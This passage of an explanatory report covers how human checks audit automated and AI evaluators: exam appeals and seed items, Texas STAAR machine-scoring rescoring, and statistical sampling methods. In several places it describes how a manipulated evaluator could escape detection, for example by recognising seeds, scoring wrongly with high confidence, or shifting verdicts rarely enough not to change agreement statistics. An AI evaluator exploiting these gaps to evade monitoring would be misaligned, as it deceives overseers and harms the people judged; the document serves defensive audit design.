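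### What appeals can and cannot find

Schools can challenge results after the exam board publishes them. A review of marking rechecks one candidate's work, while a review of moderation rechecks how the board moderated a whole school. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives separate figures for each type of review for summer 2025. The next edition, for summer 2026, is due on 10 December 2026.

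| Summer 2025 | Reviews requested | Grades challenged | Grades changed | Share of challenged grades changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE, reviews of marking | 386,000 | 225,995 | 55,575 | 24.6% |
| AS and A level, reviews of marking | 101,495 | 51,205 | 13,390 | 26.1% |
| GCSE, reviews of moderation | 600 | 14,910 | 2,740 | 18.4% |
| AS and A level, reviews of moderation | 520 | 4,905 | 250 | 5.1% |

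The boards changed 1.1% of the 6.5 million grades awarded that summer, including the few challenged on administrative grounds or through more than one kind of review. Schools choose which results to challenge, so this figure is not an error rate for all grades. The most commonly challenged GCSE grade was a 3, just below the grade 4 that many pupils need for further study.

Appeals are a poor way to find inflated marks. Hardly anyone complains about a grade that is too high, and the boards lowered fewer than 0.1% of the GCSE grades that schools challenged. Reviews of moderation are even less suitable. According to Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025), the reviewer uses the original sample again, and grades can only stay the same or go up. A review therefore won't find a false mark that the first sample missed.

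Appeals are more useful when a manipulator has lowered somebody's mark, because the victim has a reason to complain and may know the work well enough to see that the mark is wrong. For an AI evaluator, an appeals process would cover some of the cases that checks on high marks leave out, if people can see their verdicts and ask for a human review.

### Seed items

Exam boards slip already-marked answers, called seed items, into examiners' work, mainly for written exams marked on screen. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) describes how senior examiners choose some real answers after the exam and agree a definitive mark and a tolerance for each. A one-mark question would probably have no tolerance, while an eight-mark question might allow a difference of one mark.

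The examiners then mark these answers among their ordinary work without knowing which they are. An examiner whose mark differs from the definitive mark by more than the tolerance must stop marking that question while a team leader reviews their marking and gives feedback. If this keeps happening, the board may permanently give the question to someone else. The board may also correct the examiner's earlier marks, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

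Ofqual considers seeding more objective than having a team leader review marks already given, because seeing those marks can influence the team leader's judgment. For longer essays, boards sometimes use blind second marking instead, and a third examiner settles any large difference between the two marks.

Seeds given to an AI evaluator would test the evaluator itself, unlike the planted faults described earlier, which test the people who check it. People have to agree on the right verdict for each seed only once, and the evaluator can then judge it every day at almost no cost. An operator could run a set of seeds before releasing each batch and compare the verdicts with both the agreed answers and the evaluator's own earlier verdicts. Comparing with earlier verdicts filters out most honest disagreement, because a lasting difference of opinion would appear in those verdicts too.

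Seeds work well for detecting changes in an evaluator's instructions, pass mark or underlying model. If a change alters 5% of verdicts, 59 seeds that represent the ordinary work have a 95% chance of including at least one affected item. Some verdicts vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so the operator should run the seeds several times beforehand to learn how much variation is normal.

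Seeds are much weaker against cheating by the people whose work the evaluator judges. The operator picked the seeds, so nobody has doctored them. An evaluator could therefore judge every seed correctly and still accept every doctored submission. The operator can add copies of seeds that contain known kinds of interference, but good results on those are weak evidence that the evaluator can handle other kinds.

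Seeds reveal a hidden preference only if they contain whatever triggers it. In the earlier benchmark of 100 models, the evaluator wrongly passed one model on 20 of its 100 tasks. A set of 500 seeds, with five answers from each model, would have about a 67% chance of including an answer that triggers the same fault. That is only slightly better than 500 ordinary random checks, though the operator can reuse the seeds. Seeds also work only if the evaluator can't recognise them and treat them differently.

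### More checks for riskier schools

The coursework sample for a GCSE or A level depends mainly on the number of candidates. NCFE, an awarding body for vocational qualifications, also considers how much it trusts each centre (a school, college or training provider). NCFE's *External Quality Assurance Sampling Strategy* (2026) sets a minimum of three learners per qualification for an ordinary British centre. A centre with a good record can earn the right to claim certificates before NCFE has checked the work, which lowers the minimum to one learner for most qualifications. The minimum is five for centres outside Britain. If a reviewer finds problems, NCFE can ask for up to six more learners' work.

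If assessors at a centre have wrongly passed five of 50 learners, a random check of one learner has a 10% chance of finding a wrong pass. The chance rises to 28% with three learners and 42% with five. Even a starting sample of five would probably miss the problem, and the extra six learners help only if the first few look suspicious.

NCFE rates a centre as high risk for reasons such as serious faults at the last review, staffing problems, a whistleblower's report or a large change in the number of learners. Low-risk centres have stable staff and two consecutive reviews without required actions or sanctions. NCFE also makes sure its reviewers see the work of every assessor over time, so a careless or dishonest assessor can't stay out of the sample indefinitely.

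Several of these warning signs have close equivalents for an AI evaluator. An operator could check more verdicts after a change of model or instructions, when the evaluator starts judging a new kind of work, or after a tip-off. An evaluator's clean record deserves less weight than a centre's, because manipulation can start on any day. Cambridge OCR is more cautious than NCFE about relying on past records. It treats each exam season independently and warns schools that marks accepted in one season may not be accepted in the next.

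Some rules require checks on particular candidates' work. If a teacher has to mark the work of a relative or close friend, JCQ requires the school to submit that work for moderation whether or not it is in the sample. For its digital skills qualifications, NCFE checks every result within the range where the pass mark may fall. Once the pass mark is set, it checks results at and around that mark. This concentrates human checking where a change of one or two marks would alter the outcome, which is where the 2012 clustering occurred. It would miss a manipulator who gives very poor work a score well above the pass mark, so an operator who adopts this rule still needs to check a random sample of those higher results.

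## What has human rescoring of machine-marked exams found?

Unlike English exam boards, which recheck marks given by teachers, Texas rechecks marks that a machine gives to millions of answers a year. It has published enough detail to show which answers people review. Disputes in Texas are about ordinary error, not manipulation, but the same checks would have to catch both.

The tests are the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from third grade, at about age eight, through high school. A 2023 redesign gave the tests six or seven times as many written questions. Since December 2023 a scoring engine has marked the English answers, while people still mark all the Spanish ones. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that the state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year on human scorers.

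The engine is much narrower than a chatbot. Contractors train it for each question on answers that people have already scored, and it uses features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning to predict the score a person would give. Hidden instructions like those in the research papers would probably not affect it, though pupils could still learn which features raise their scores.

### How much of the checking is random

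At least 25% of answers go to human scorers as a way to monitor the scoring engine, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The agency separately states that people also score unusual answers and those where the engine has "low confidence", meaning a low estimated chance that its score matches a human's. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a regional service centre's guide for schools, counts the doubtful answers as part of the 25%, which would mean that the 25% is not entirely a random sample.

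The distinction matters because an answer that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence will normally reach a person only through the random sample. The Texas Education Agency's technical report on 9.69 million answers from the reading and writing tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, supports the service centre's interpretation.

| Why a person scored the answer | Share of all answers | Share of human-scored answers |
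|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9.6% | 34% |
| Low confidence | 16.4% | 58% |
| Unusual answer or score | 2.3% | 8% |
| Total | 28.2% | 100% |

People audit about 10%, not 25%, of the answers that the engine does not flag as low-confidence. The low-confidence group is larger than planned because the contractor retrained the engine during scoring, and people were sent roughly the tenth of answers that each version scored with the least confidence.

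Some answers had no chance of a human check. The engine automatically gives a zero to essays that meet certain fixed criteria, such as having eight words or fewer or being mostly copied from the question or reading passage. These made up about 10% of all essays and 16% of third-grade essays. The random sample appears to exclude them, since it contains 9.0% of all essays, a tenth of the remaining 90%. After the December 2023 tests, the agency had told schools in *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024) that trained people scored very short and copied answers.

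Most of these zeros are probably right, because a computer can count words reliably. But if a fault or an intruder put good essays into this group, the human checks would never find them. Closing this gap would take little work, because 300 random checks that found no wrongful zeros would put an upper limit of about 1% on their rate.

### What the random checks can detect

The human scorers don't see the engine's score, which avoids the anchoring problem described earlier. They agree with the engine about as often as they agree with each other, except where the engine has low confidence. The figures below are averages for the 16 short-answer questions in the Texas Education Agency's technical report.

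| Short answers | Two people give the same score | Engine and people give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine's small advantage in the random sample doesn't prove that it marks better than a person, because the agency compares it with the final human score, which an expert has sometimes corrected after two scorers disagreed. The second row shows that the confidence measure picks out harder answers. Agreement is much lower on essays. For the quality of ideas, which is worth up to six points, the engine and the human scorers gave the same score on 54% of randomly selected essays and 38% of low-confidence ones.

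The agency uses the random sample mainly to monitor averages. In one of its tests, the engine fails on a short-answer question if its rate of agreement with people is more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two people agree with each other. The average question had about 404,000 answers, so an engine that had matched human agreement could start disagreeing with people on another 20,000 answers to a question and still pass that test. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers if the engine doesn't match human scoring well enough.

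The same sample could support a much stricter test. It contains about 40,000 answers for each short-answer question, enough for the earlier method of counting disagreements to detect a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the disagreement rate, or some 2,300 manipulated verdicts. But the honest disagreement rate is hard to know in advance, because agreement ranged from 72% on one question to 98% on another and most questions are new each year.

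Looking at individual answers would be even more sensitive. If someone had manipulated 29 scores that the engine gave with high confidence, a 10% random sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The human scorer would probably give that answer a different score, and the pupil would receive the human score. But the published procedure would then add the disagreement to the daily statistics without requiring anyone to find out why the scores differed.

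### Rescoring on request

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to mark the answer again. The agency charges $50 but waives the fee if the score rises, and it doesn't allow scores to fall. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives these results:

| Sent for rescoring | Number | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 | about 43% |
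| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a small West Texas district, 2025 | 79 | about 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025 (by late July) | about 21,600 | 28% |

At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests and turned seven fails in English into passes. One pupil whose fail became a pass could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team.

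None of these percentages is the engine's error rate. Districts chose which tests to send and had good reason to pick those whose scores were most likely to rise. Money also affected the choice. If Dallas paid for every unchanged test, its 2025 bill was about $176,000, and the high school's principal doubted that parents there would risk $50 themselves. The agency also said that human scorers had originally given some of the disputed scores.

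The rule against lowering scores also limits the data, because a result counts as no change even if the second scorer would have given a lower mark. As with the English appeals, a manipulation that inflated scores would hardly appear in these figures.

Even if an engine is sound, rescoring will raise many scores, because people disagree about essays. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human scorers gave different scores for ideas on 46% of essays. Their average scores were nearly equal, so the human score was probably higher in about half of those cases. Rescoring essays at random, without lowering any scores, would then have raised about 23% of them on ideas alone. The statewide figure of 28% comes from a different year and includes other kinds of answers, but it is not far above what ordinary disagreement could produce.

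The third-grade results seem more likely to reflect something specific to that grade, perhaps the question, the engine or one of the automatic rules, than selection alone. In nearly 40% of the Dallas third-grade cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Selection could explain this if Dallas staff were very good at spotting badly scored essays, but the district also chose the tests for its other grades, and only about 30% of those scores rose. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring.

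The random sample could help settle it. In 2024 people scored about 30,000 randomly selected third-grade essays. A sample of that size from 2025 would show how often the engine scored essays four or more points too low, and the districts' choices wouldn't affect the result. If it showed nothing unusual, the next step would be to check the automatic zeros, which the sample leaves out.

### The agency's reply and the court's

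The agency pointed out that the increased scores were a tiny part of the total. Texas pupils took more than three million reading tests that year, so the roughly 6,200 changes amounted to about 0.2%. Using that figure as an error rate would assume that every unchallenged test was scored correctly. In a letter to the Alpine superintendent, an official attributed the discrepancies to the scoring scale and "the inherent variability in evaluating writing", not to automated scoring.

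In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against several districts that had sued the state education commissioner over the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". He also relied on the state's experts, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who sits on a committee that advises Texas on its tests. Ho attributed the fall in scores to a real decline in achievement.

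Brister's point is sound for a one-point difference on an essay, but weaker for a difference of four points out of ten, which is hard to explain as two reasonable readings of the same work. The agency also treats the human score as correct, since under its rules that score replaces the engine's whenever both exist.

David DeMatthews, who studies education policy at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results were concerning but not decisive evidence against the engine. He worried more about long-term monitoring because, he said, "people stop checking."

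### Two later reviews in Texas

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when a pupil's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). These rescores no longer depend on a district's choice or on someone paying for an appeal. But the rule doesn't cover pupils just above a boundary, so it would miss scores that a manipulator had raised just past it.

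In 2026 another review raised scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, helping some 27,200 pupils, according to The Texas Tribune. The agency says the engine had scored none of the answers involved, so comparing this figure with the 28% from the appeals would not show that the engine is usually right. These were "text entry" answers, in which a pupil types a number, word or short phrase. Experts had decided to accept more versions of the correct answer, such as "ferst" for "first", an example given by an agency spokesman.

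We therefore can't infer anything about the engine's accuracy on essays from the 1.7%. The agency's review is still a better way to measure a problem than waiting for complaints, because the agency went through the exams itself. However, the review only allowed scores to go up.

### Evidence from other testing programmes

Machines have also agreed well with human scorers outside Texas. In 2023 the US Department of Education ran a contest to score open-ended mathematics answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national survey of what pupils know. The winning systems agreed with human scorers as closely as two humans agreed with each other, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023). But pupils receive no individual scores from that survey and have little reason to game it, so the result is weak evidence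 about exams that give individual scores and that pupils have reason to game.

Massachusetts provides a more direct test of spot-checking. A computer scores essays in grades 3 to 8 first and people rescore 10% of them, while every grade 10 essay gets both a human and a computer score, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025). In 2025 a temporary technical fault caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. One essay that received zero out of seven deserved a six. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem after the state had sent preliminary results to districts, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The testing contractor then rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches.

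If the 10% was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the wrong scores, so sample size was not the problem. The fault may have occurred after the human checks, for instance when a computer recorded the scores, and then no number of earlier checks would have found it. Or the checks may have included the wrong scores without anyone recognising a pattern. If people ordinarily disagreed with the computer on 20% of essays, 75,000 checks would produce 15,000 disagreements, and the 140 would be easy to overlook unless someone examined the largest differences separately.

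### Whether AI may mark alone

In Texas, about 72% of the written answers in the spring 2024 reading and writing tests were scored only by machine. *Using AI in marking* (2026), from England's exam regulator Ofqual, says that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" and that using it as the sole means of awarding marks breaks England's current rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces the ban to Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins with "A person".

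Ofqual also objects that AI marks may be biased or inaccurate, and that a pupil who wants to challenge a mark may get no reliable explanation of it. More accurate models would resolve only some of these problems, because a correct mark can still be impossible to explain. The regulator published an updated policy in July 2026, but its approach "remains the same", according to the notice reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

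Williamson sets out the reasoning in a longer working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026). She argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that an AI system marks validly. She also warns that the confidence measures of current AI models don't necessarily reflect their real accuracy, which is a serious problem for any scheme that sends people only the low-confidence answers. She suggests that if AI became the main marker, people could re-mark all the answers, re-mark some of them, or only monitor the statistics. She leaves open how much human involvement would be enough, and Ofqual has set no audit rate.

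The e-Assessment Association, whose members include technology companies, wants faster progress. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* (2026), it argues that human markers also tire and their standards drift, so AI should be judged on whether it can improve a process that already relies on several checks. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers and sent low-confidence ones to people. The association doesn't mention random checks of the high-confidence marks, which would catch errors that this referral system misses.

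Ofqual and the association agree on one use of AI, which is checking the work of human markers. A person marks every answer, and the AI flags marks that look wrong so that someone can review them. A compromised AI could leave a bad mark unflagged or waste reviewers' time on good ones, but it could not change a pupil's mark without a person's agreement.

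## Do statistical methods that combine AI and human verdicts need fewer checks?

These methods need fewer human checks if the aim is to estimate an average, such as the pass rate people would have given. An operator can sometimes cut the number of checks by half or more by also using the AI's verdicts on the items nobody rechecked. But those verdicts don't help to find a rare manipulation, and doing fewer human checks makes one easier to miss.

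### Correcting the AI's average

Suppose an AI examiner passes 8,000 of 10,000 essays (80%), and people recheck 500 chosen at random. The AI passed 410 of those 500 (82%), but people pass only 385 (77%), so the AI's pass rate is about five points too high. Subtracting five points from 80% gives an estimate of 75% for the whole batch. The humans' own figure of 77% is less reliable because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of essays the AI passed than the whole batch did.

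Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) traces an equivalent method to 2018, when Chaganty and colleagues applied it to older automatic measures of text quality. The method made human labels only about 10% more efficient because those measures predicted human opinion poorly.

A more general version lets the operator check some items more often than others:

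estimate = average over all items of [ *a* + (*r*/*π*) × (*h* − *a*) ]

Here *a* is the AI's score for an item and *h* is a person's score. The operator sets *π*, the chance that a person checks the item, and *r* is 1 if someone does and 0 if not. Every item counts at the AI's score, and a checked item also adds the difference between the two scores, multiplied by 1/*π*, which is called inverse-probability weighting. If people check one short answer in ten, each checked answer stands for ten.

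The estimate is right on average even when the AI is wrong. Over many random draws, *r*/*π* averages 1, so the AI's score is added once and subtracted once, leaving the human score. An AI that scored at random would widen the margin of error but not bias the result. Kim calls the estimate "doubly robust", a statistical term meaning that it is valid if either the predicted human scores or the selection probabilities are correct. The probabilities are always correct because the operator chooses them.

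Every item must have some chance of being selected for human scoring, though. The essays that Texas's scoring engine automatically gave zero appear to have had no such chance, so no weighting could correct for errors among them. The method also treats the human score as correct, which is a strong assumption for essays.

### How many human reviews the AI saves

Kim's method starts from *n**, the number of human reviews an operator would need without any help from the AI. The saving depends on *R*², the squared correlation between human and AI ratings. It is 0 if the AI's ratings say nothing about the human ones and 1 if they predict them perfectly. If the AI rates *N* items and people review a random share *π* of them, the plan is precise enough when:

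*σ*²/*n** = (1/*N*) × [ *σ*² + ((1 − *π*)/*π*) × *σ*²(1 − *R*²) ]

The left side is the variance of an average from *n** human reviews, where *σ*² is the variance of the human ratings. On the right, the first term is the variance that would remain if people reviewed all *N* items. The second is the penalty for relying on the AI for the rest, which shrinks as people review more or the AI predicts better. Replacing *π* with *n*/*N* and solving for *n*, the number of human reviews, gives:

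*n* = (1 − *R*²) / (1/*n** − *R*²/*N*)

In Kim's example, the operator wants the precision that 200 human reviews would give, *R*² is 0.7, and the AI rates 2,000 items. The formula gives 0.3 / (0.005 − 0.00035), or 65 human reviews.

Extra AI ratings soon stop helping. As *N* grows, *n* falls towards a floor of *n**(1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this example, so people would still have to review 60 items even if the AI rated a million. When the AI predicts poorly, there is little to gain. With an *R*² of 0.1, matching 100 human-only reviews takes 95 human reviews with 200 AI ratings and 92 with 400. With an *R*² of 0.8, it takes 33 human reviews with 200 AI ratings and 25 with 400.

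Kim also shows how to divide the reviews between two kinds of item. Suppose the AI rates 500 of each, with an *R*² of 0.8 for one kind and 0.3 for the other. To match 200 human reviews with as few as possible, people review 33 of the well-predicted items and 61 of the others. Dividing reviews this way saves at most 12.9% in Kim's examples compared with reviewing both kinds at the same rate, and only about 2% when the *R*² values are 0.6 and 0.3.

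### What 65 reviews can detect

By the detection formula, 65 random reviews have a 48% chance of including at least one manipulated verdict if 1% of verdicts are manipulated, and a 6% chance if 0.1% are. The table repeats the calculation for AIs of different quality. Each plan in the table has 2,000 AI ratings available and estimates the average as precisely as 200 human reviews would alone.

| *R*² | Human reviews needed | Chance of including a manipulated verdict at 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
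|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 106 | 66% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 65 | 48% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20% | 2% |

The better the AI predicts human ratings, the fewer reviews the plan requires and the more likely it is to miss a manipulation. Even the 200 reviews in the top row are fewer than the 299 needed for a 95% chance of detection at 1% prevalence. The chances in the table assume a checker who makes no mistakes.

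AI ratings make the average more precise because most of them are close to what a person would have said. A manipulated verdict that nobody reviews counts the same as any other AI rating. If a person does review a false pass, the estimated pass rate falls by 1/65, or 1.5 points. For a pass rate near 90%, that is well within the margin of error of about four points either way.

If someone changes 1% of the verdicts from fail to pass, the pass rate rises by one percentage point, and the correction removes that increase on average. The operator may then report an accurate pass rate without learning that the evaluator is compromised.

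The same reviews can serve both estimation and detection. If an operator makes 299 random reviews for detection and combines them with the 2,000 AI ratings, the average is as precise as one from about 740 human reviews. It therefore makes sense to calculate both sample sizes and use the larger, usually the one for detection when manipulation is rare.

### Choosing the checks as the verdicts arrive

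In prediction-powered inference, people normally check a uniform random sample, so they spend time on items the AI already predicts well. In active inference, the operator checks uncertain items more often and corrects for the uneven selection with inverse-probability weighting. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for verdicts that arrive one at a time.

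Several cheap AI judges score each new item. A statistical model, fitted to items that people have already labelled, uses those scores to estimate how uncertain the human label is. A random draw then selects items for human checks, and each item's chance of selection is proportional to that uncertainty but never below a fixed minimum. The minimum gives every item some chance of being checked and keeps the weights from becoming enormous.

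Gao and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used it to estimate how often a DeepSeek model made the same choice as the human, which was about 62% of the time. To get an interval ten percentage points wide, their method needed about 870 human labels and the best competing method about 1,100. That competitor also used AI predictions to choose its checks, so the 21% saving is over an already efficient design. Both methods needed many labels because their intervals must stay valid even if the operator looks at the results after every label and stops at any point. With a sample size fixed in advance, about 360 ordinary human labels would give an interval of the same width.

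They also simulated three AI judges with a shared blind spot. On about 8% of items, all three judges' scores moved in the opposite direction to a hidden factor behind the human labels. The intervals still contained the true average at least 95% of the time, and the method still needed fewer labels than competing methods. This is good evidence that a shared blind spot doesn't spoil the estimate of the average. But the method didn't have to identify the items in the blind spot, and 8% is a much larger share than a careful manipulator would need.

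For detection, the minimum audit rate matters more than the average. Suppose people check 20% of verdicts overall but only 2% of those that look predictable. If 20 manipulated verdicts all look predictable, the chance that people check at least one is 33%. If people checked all verdicts at a uniform rate of 20%, the chance would be 99%.

Disagreement among AI judges is a poor guide to which items people should check. In the same series of simulations, checking items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse than checking at random, because the value of a check depends on how uncertain the human label is. Judges can also agree and all be wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models with human labels on three language tasks and found that the models' errors overlapped so much that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

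### How good the AI has to be

Kim's *R*² of 0.7 is optimistic for some of the evaluations that developers care about most. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *R*²). In one case they considered, the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, as may happen when an older model judges a new one. *R*² is then at most 0.5 for pass-or-fail scores, so the AI can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In Kim's example, people would have to review at least 106 items instead of 65.

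The savings were usually smaller in practice. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a benchmark of chatbot answers, AI judges more than halved the number of human labels needed only when strong models judged a much weaker one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is mathematical and applies equally to newer ones. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from a twofold saving to a fourfold one. Larger savings are also possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof that a computer can check.

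A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any of this. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge passes a random 90% of its answers without reading them. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and its pass rate matches the model's accuracy. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so *R*² is zero and the judge saves no human labels.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations to find out when the correction is worth using. The gain was negligible at an *R*² of 0.2 and became useful at about 0.4, where each human label was as informative as roughly one and a half labels without the correction. Arawjo also tested what happens when researchers compare two equally good systems using uncorrected AI scores. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement with humans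 was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level often described as almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge makes little random error, so even a small bias towards one system looks like a real difference.

A manipulation in favour of one system has the same effect, which is a good reason to correct each system's score separately. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system. In the earlier benchmark, 30 labels for the favoured model would almost certainly include at least one of its false passes, but 30 for each of the 100 models would require 3,000 labels.

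If people and the AI judge agree on every item in a sample of only 30, the correction is zero and the formula treats the judge as flawless, even though the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10% by the rule of three. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items for each system, one that the judge scored slightly too high and one slightly too low, so that the calculation includes some uncertainty.

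### Testing against a safety limit

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small set of answers to measure how often the AI judge misses a real failure and how often it flags a good answer by mistake. The judge then labels a much larger set, and the test allows for both kinds of error and for the uncertainty in measuring them.

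Suppose the failure-rate limit is 25% and people label 100 answers, 25 of them failures. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers, so it would flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 AI verdicts and a 5% risk of certifying a bad model, the test passes the model if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its answers, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 19%. With the 100 human labels alone, the failure rate would have to be below about 18%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a failure rate of 24% would be low enough. The 10,000 AI verdicts therefore add little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap".

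Feng and colleagues' test beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough, and prediction-powered methods usually did better than their test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that corrected AI judging beats human-only evaluation only under certain conditions. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare. If 1% of answers are failures, 100 human labels have a 37% chance of including no failures, which leaves no way to estimate how often the judge catches them.

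Other researchers try to choose a better set of items for people to label. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) derives a bound on the number of human labels needed to measure how well a judge agrees with people. It also tests seven ways of choosing the items, which improved precision by up to 41% over random selection. A follow-up, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with those models on the full set. This reduced the human labels needed by 32.5%.

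That method gives up the guarantee of being right on average in exchange for smaller errors overall. This trade is reasonable for measuring a judge's general reliability but bad for detecting a compromised one. The method favours subsets that look typical, so a subset that looks odd because of several manipulated verdicts may be one of the 19 it discards.

### When the evaluator changes after the pilot

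An operator has to know *R*² before deciding how many items people should review, so operators usually estimate it in a pilot study. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overestimate *R*², which leads the operator to plan too few human reviews. The estimate is also too high, with the same result, if the evaluator is compromised after the pilot.

A rare manipulation barely changes *R*². Suppose half of all items deserve to pass and *R*² is 0.70. If someone changes 1% of the verdicts from correct fails to false passes, *R*² falls to about 0.67, a drop too small to detect with 65 reviews. The estimate of the average stays almost as precise, but a stable *R*² is not evidence that the evaluator is sound.

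A large manipulation does more damage. If 20% of the verdicts change in the same way, *R*² falls to about 0.23, and the 65 reviews and 2,000 AI ratings are then only as precise as about 83 human reviews, not 200. The estimate is still right on average, but its margin of error is more than 1.5 times as wide as planned. An operator will see the margin widen if they calculate it from the latest reviews, but will overstate the precision if they keep using the pilot's *R*². Kim suggests planning with a low *R*², which also leaves some room for such a change.

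Allocating reviews by *R*² adds another weakness, because an evaluator's good record lowers the chance of discovering later manipulation. In Kim's plan with two kinds of item, people review 33 of 500 items of the kind where the AI did well in the pilot and 61 of 500 of the kind where it did badly. If someone later manipulates ten verdicts of the first kind, people have about a 50% chance of reviewing at least one, compared with 73% for the second kind. Gao and colleagues' method updates its estimates as new labels arrive, but they assume that the mix of items and the judges' behaviour stay constant, and they leave such changes to future work.

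### Measuring rare violations on a content platform

Content platforms use inverse-probability weighting to measure rare events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, makes a daily estimate of the share of views that went to content breaking a particular rule.

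A uniform sample would contain few violations, so the system is more likely to pick posts with many views and a high risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection. The calculation weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the risk scores don't distort the estimate. In three policy areas, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

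Such a sample is better for detection as well as estimation. If an operator of an AI evaluator had a score that made manipulated verdicts ten times as common in the sample, a prevalence of 0.1% would become 1%, and 299 checks would be as likely to find a manipulated verdict as 2,995 checks chosen at random. The gain depends entirely on the score being high for the kind of manipulation that is happening.

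At Pinterest, an AI labels the sampled posts, and people check a random part of its work. When violations are rare, the AI's false flags can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 0.1% of posts break a rule, and the AI catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of innocent posts. It will flag about 1.1% of posts in a uniform sample, and only one flag in 12 will be correct. An operator can estimate the false-flag rate and subtract the false flags, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in that estimate is as large as the true prevalence. Measuring the false-flag rate to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 human labels.

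Violations with low risk scores are another difficulty because they seldom enter the sample, and each one that does has a large weight. Dobi and colleagues note that a few such posts can change a whole day's estimate, so Pinterest keeps the details of every sampled post and has people review them to see whether the change is real.

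## When do checks aimed by anomaly scores beat random ones?

Checks aimed by an anomaly score beat random ones when manipulated verdicts are more common among the verdicts the score flags than in the whole batch. An anomaly score is a machine-computed number that ranks verdicts by how unusual they look. A targeted check is a human check on a verdict that looks suspicious, for instance because it ranks high on such a score. With a good score, 300 targeted checks can be almost certain to find a manipulated verdict when 300 random checks would probably find none, but the targeted checks will also find none if the manipulated verdicts get ordinary scores.

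### What an anomaly score can use

Disagreement between AI judges is an easy clue to collect. The operator has a second model judge every item and sends people the ones where the verdicts differ. This exposes an error only if the second judge doesn't make it too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

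*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

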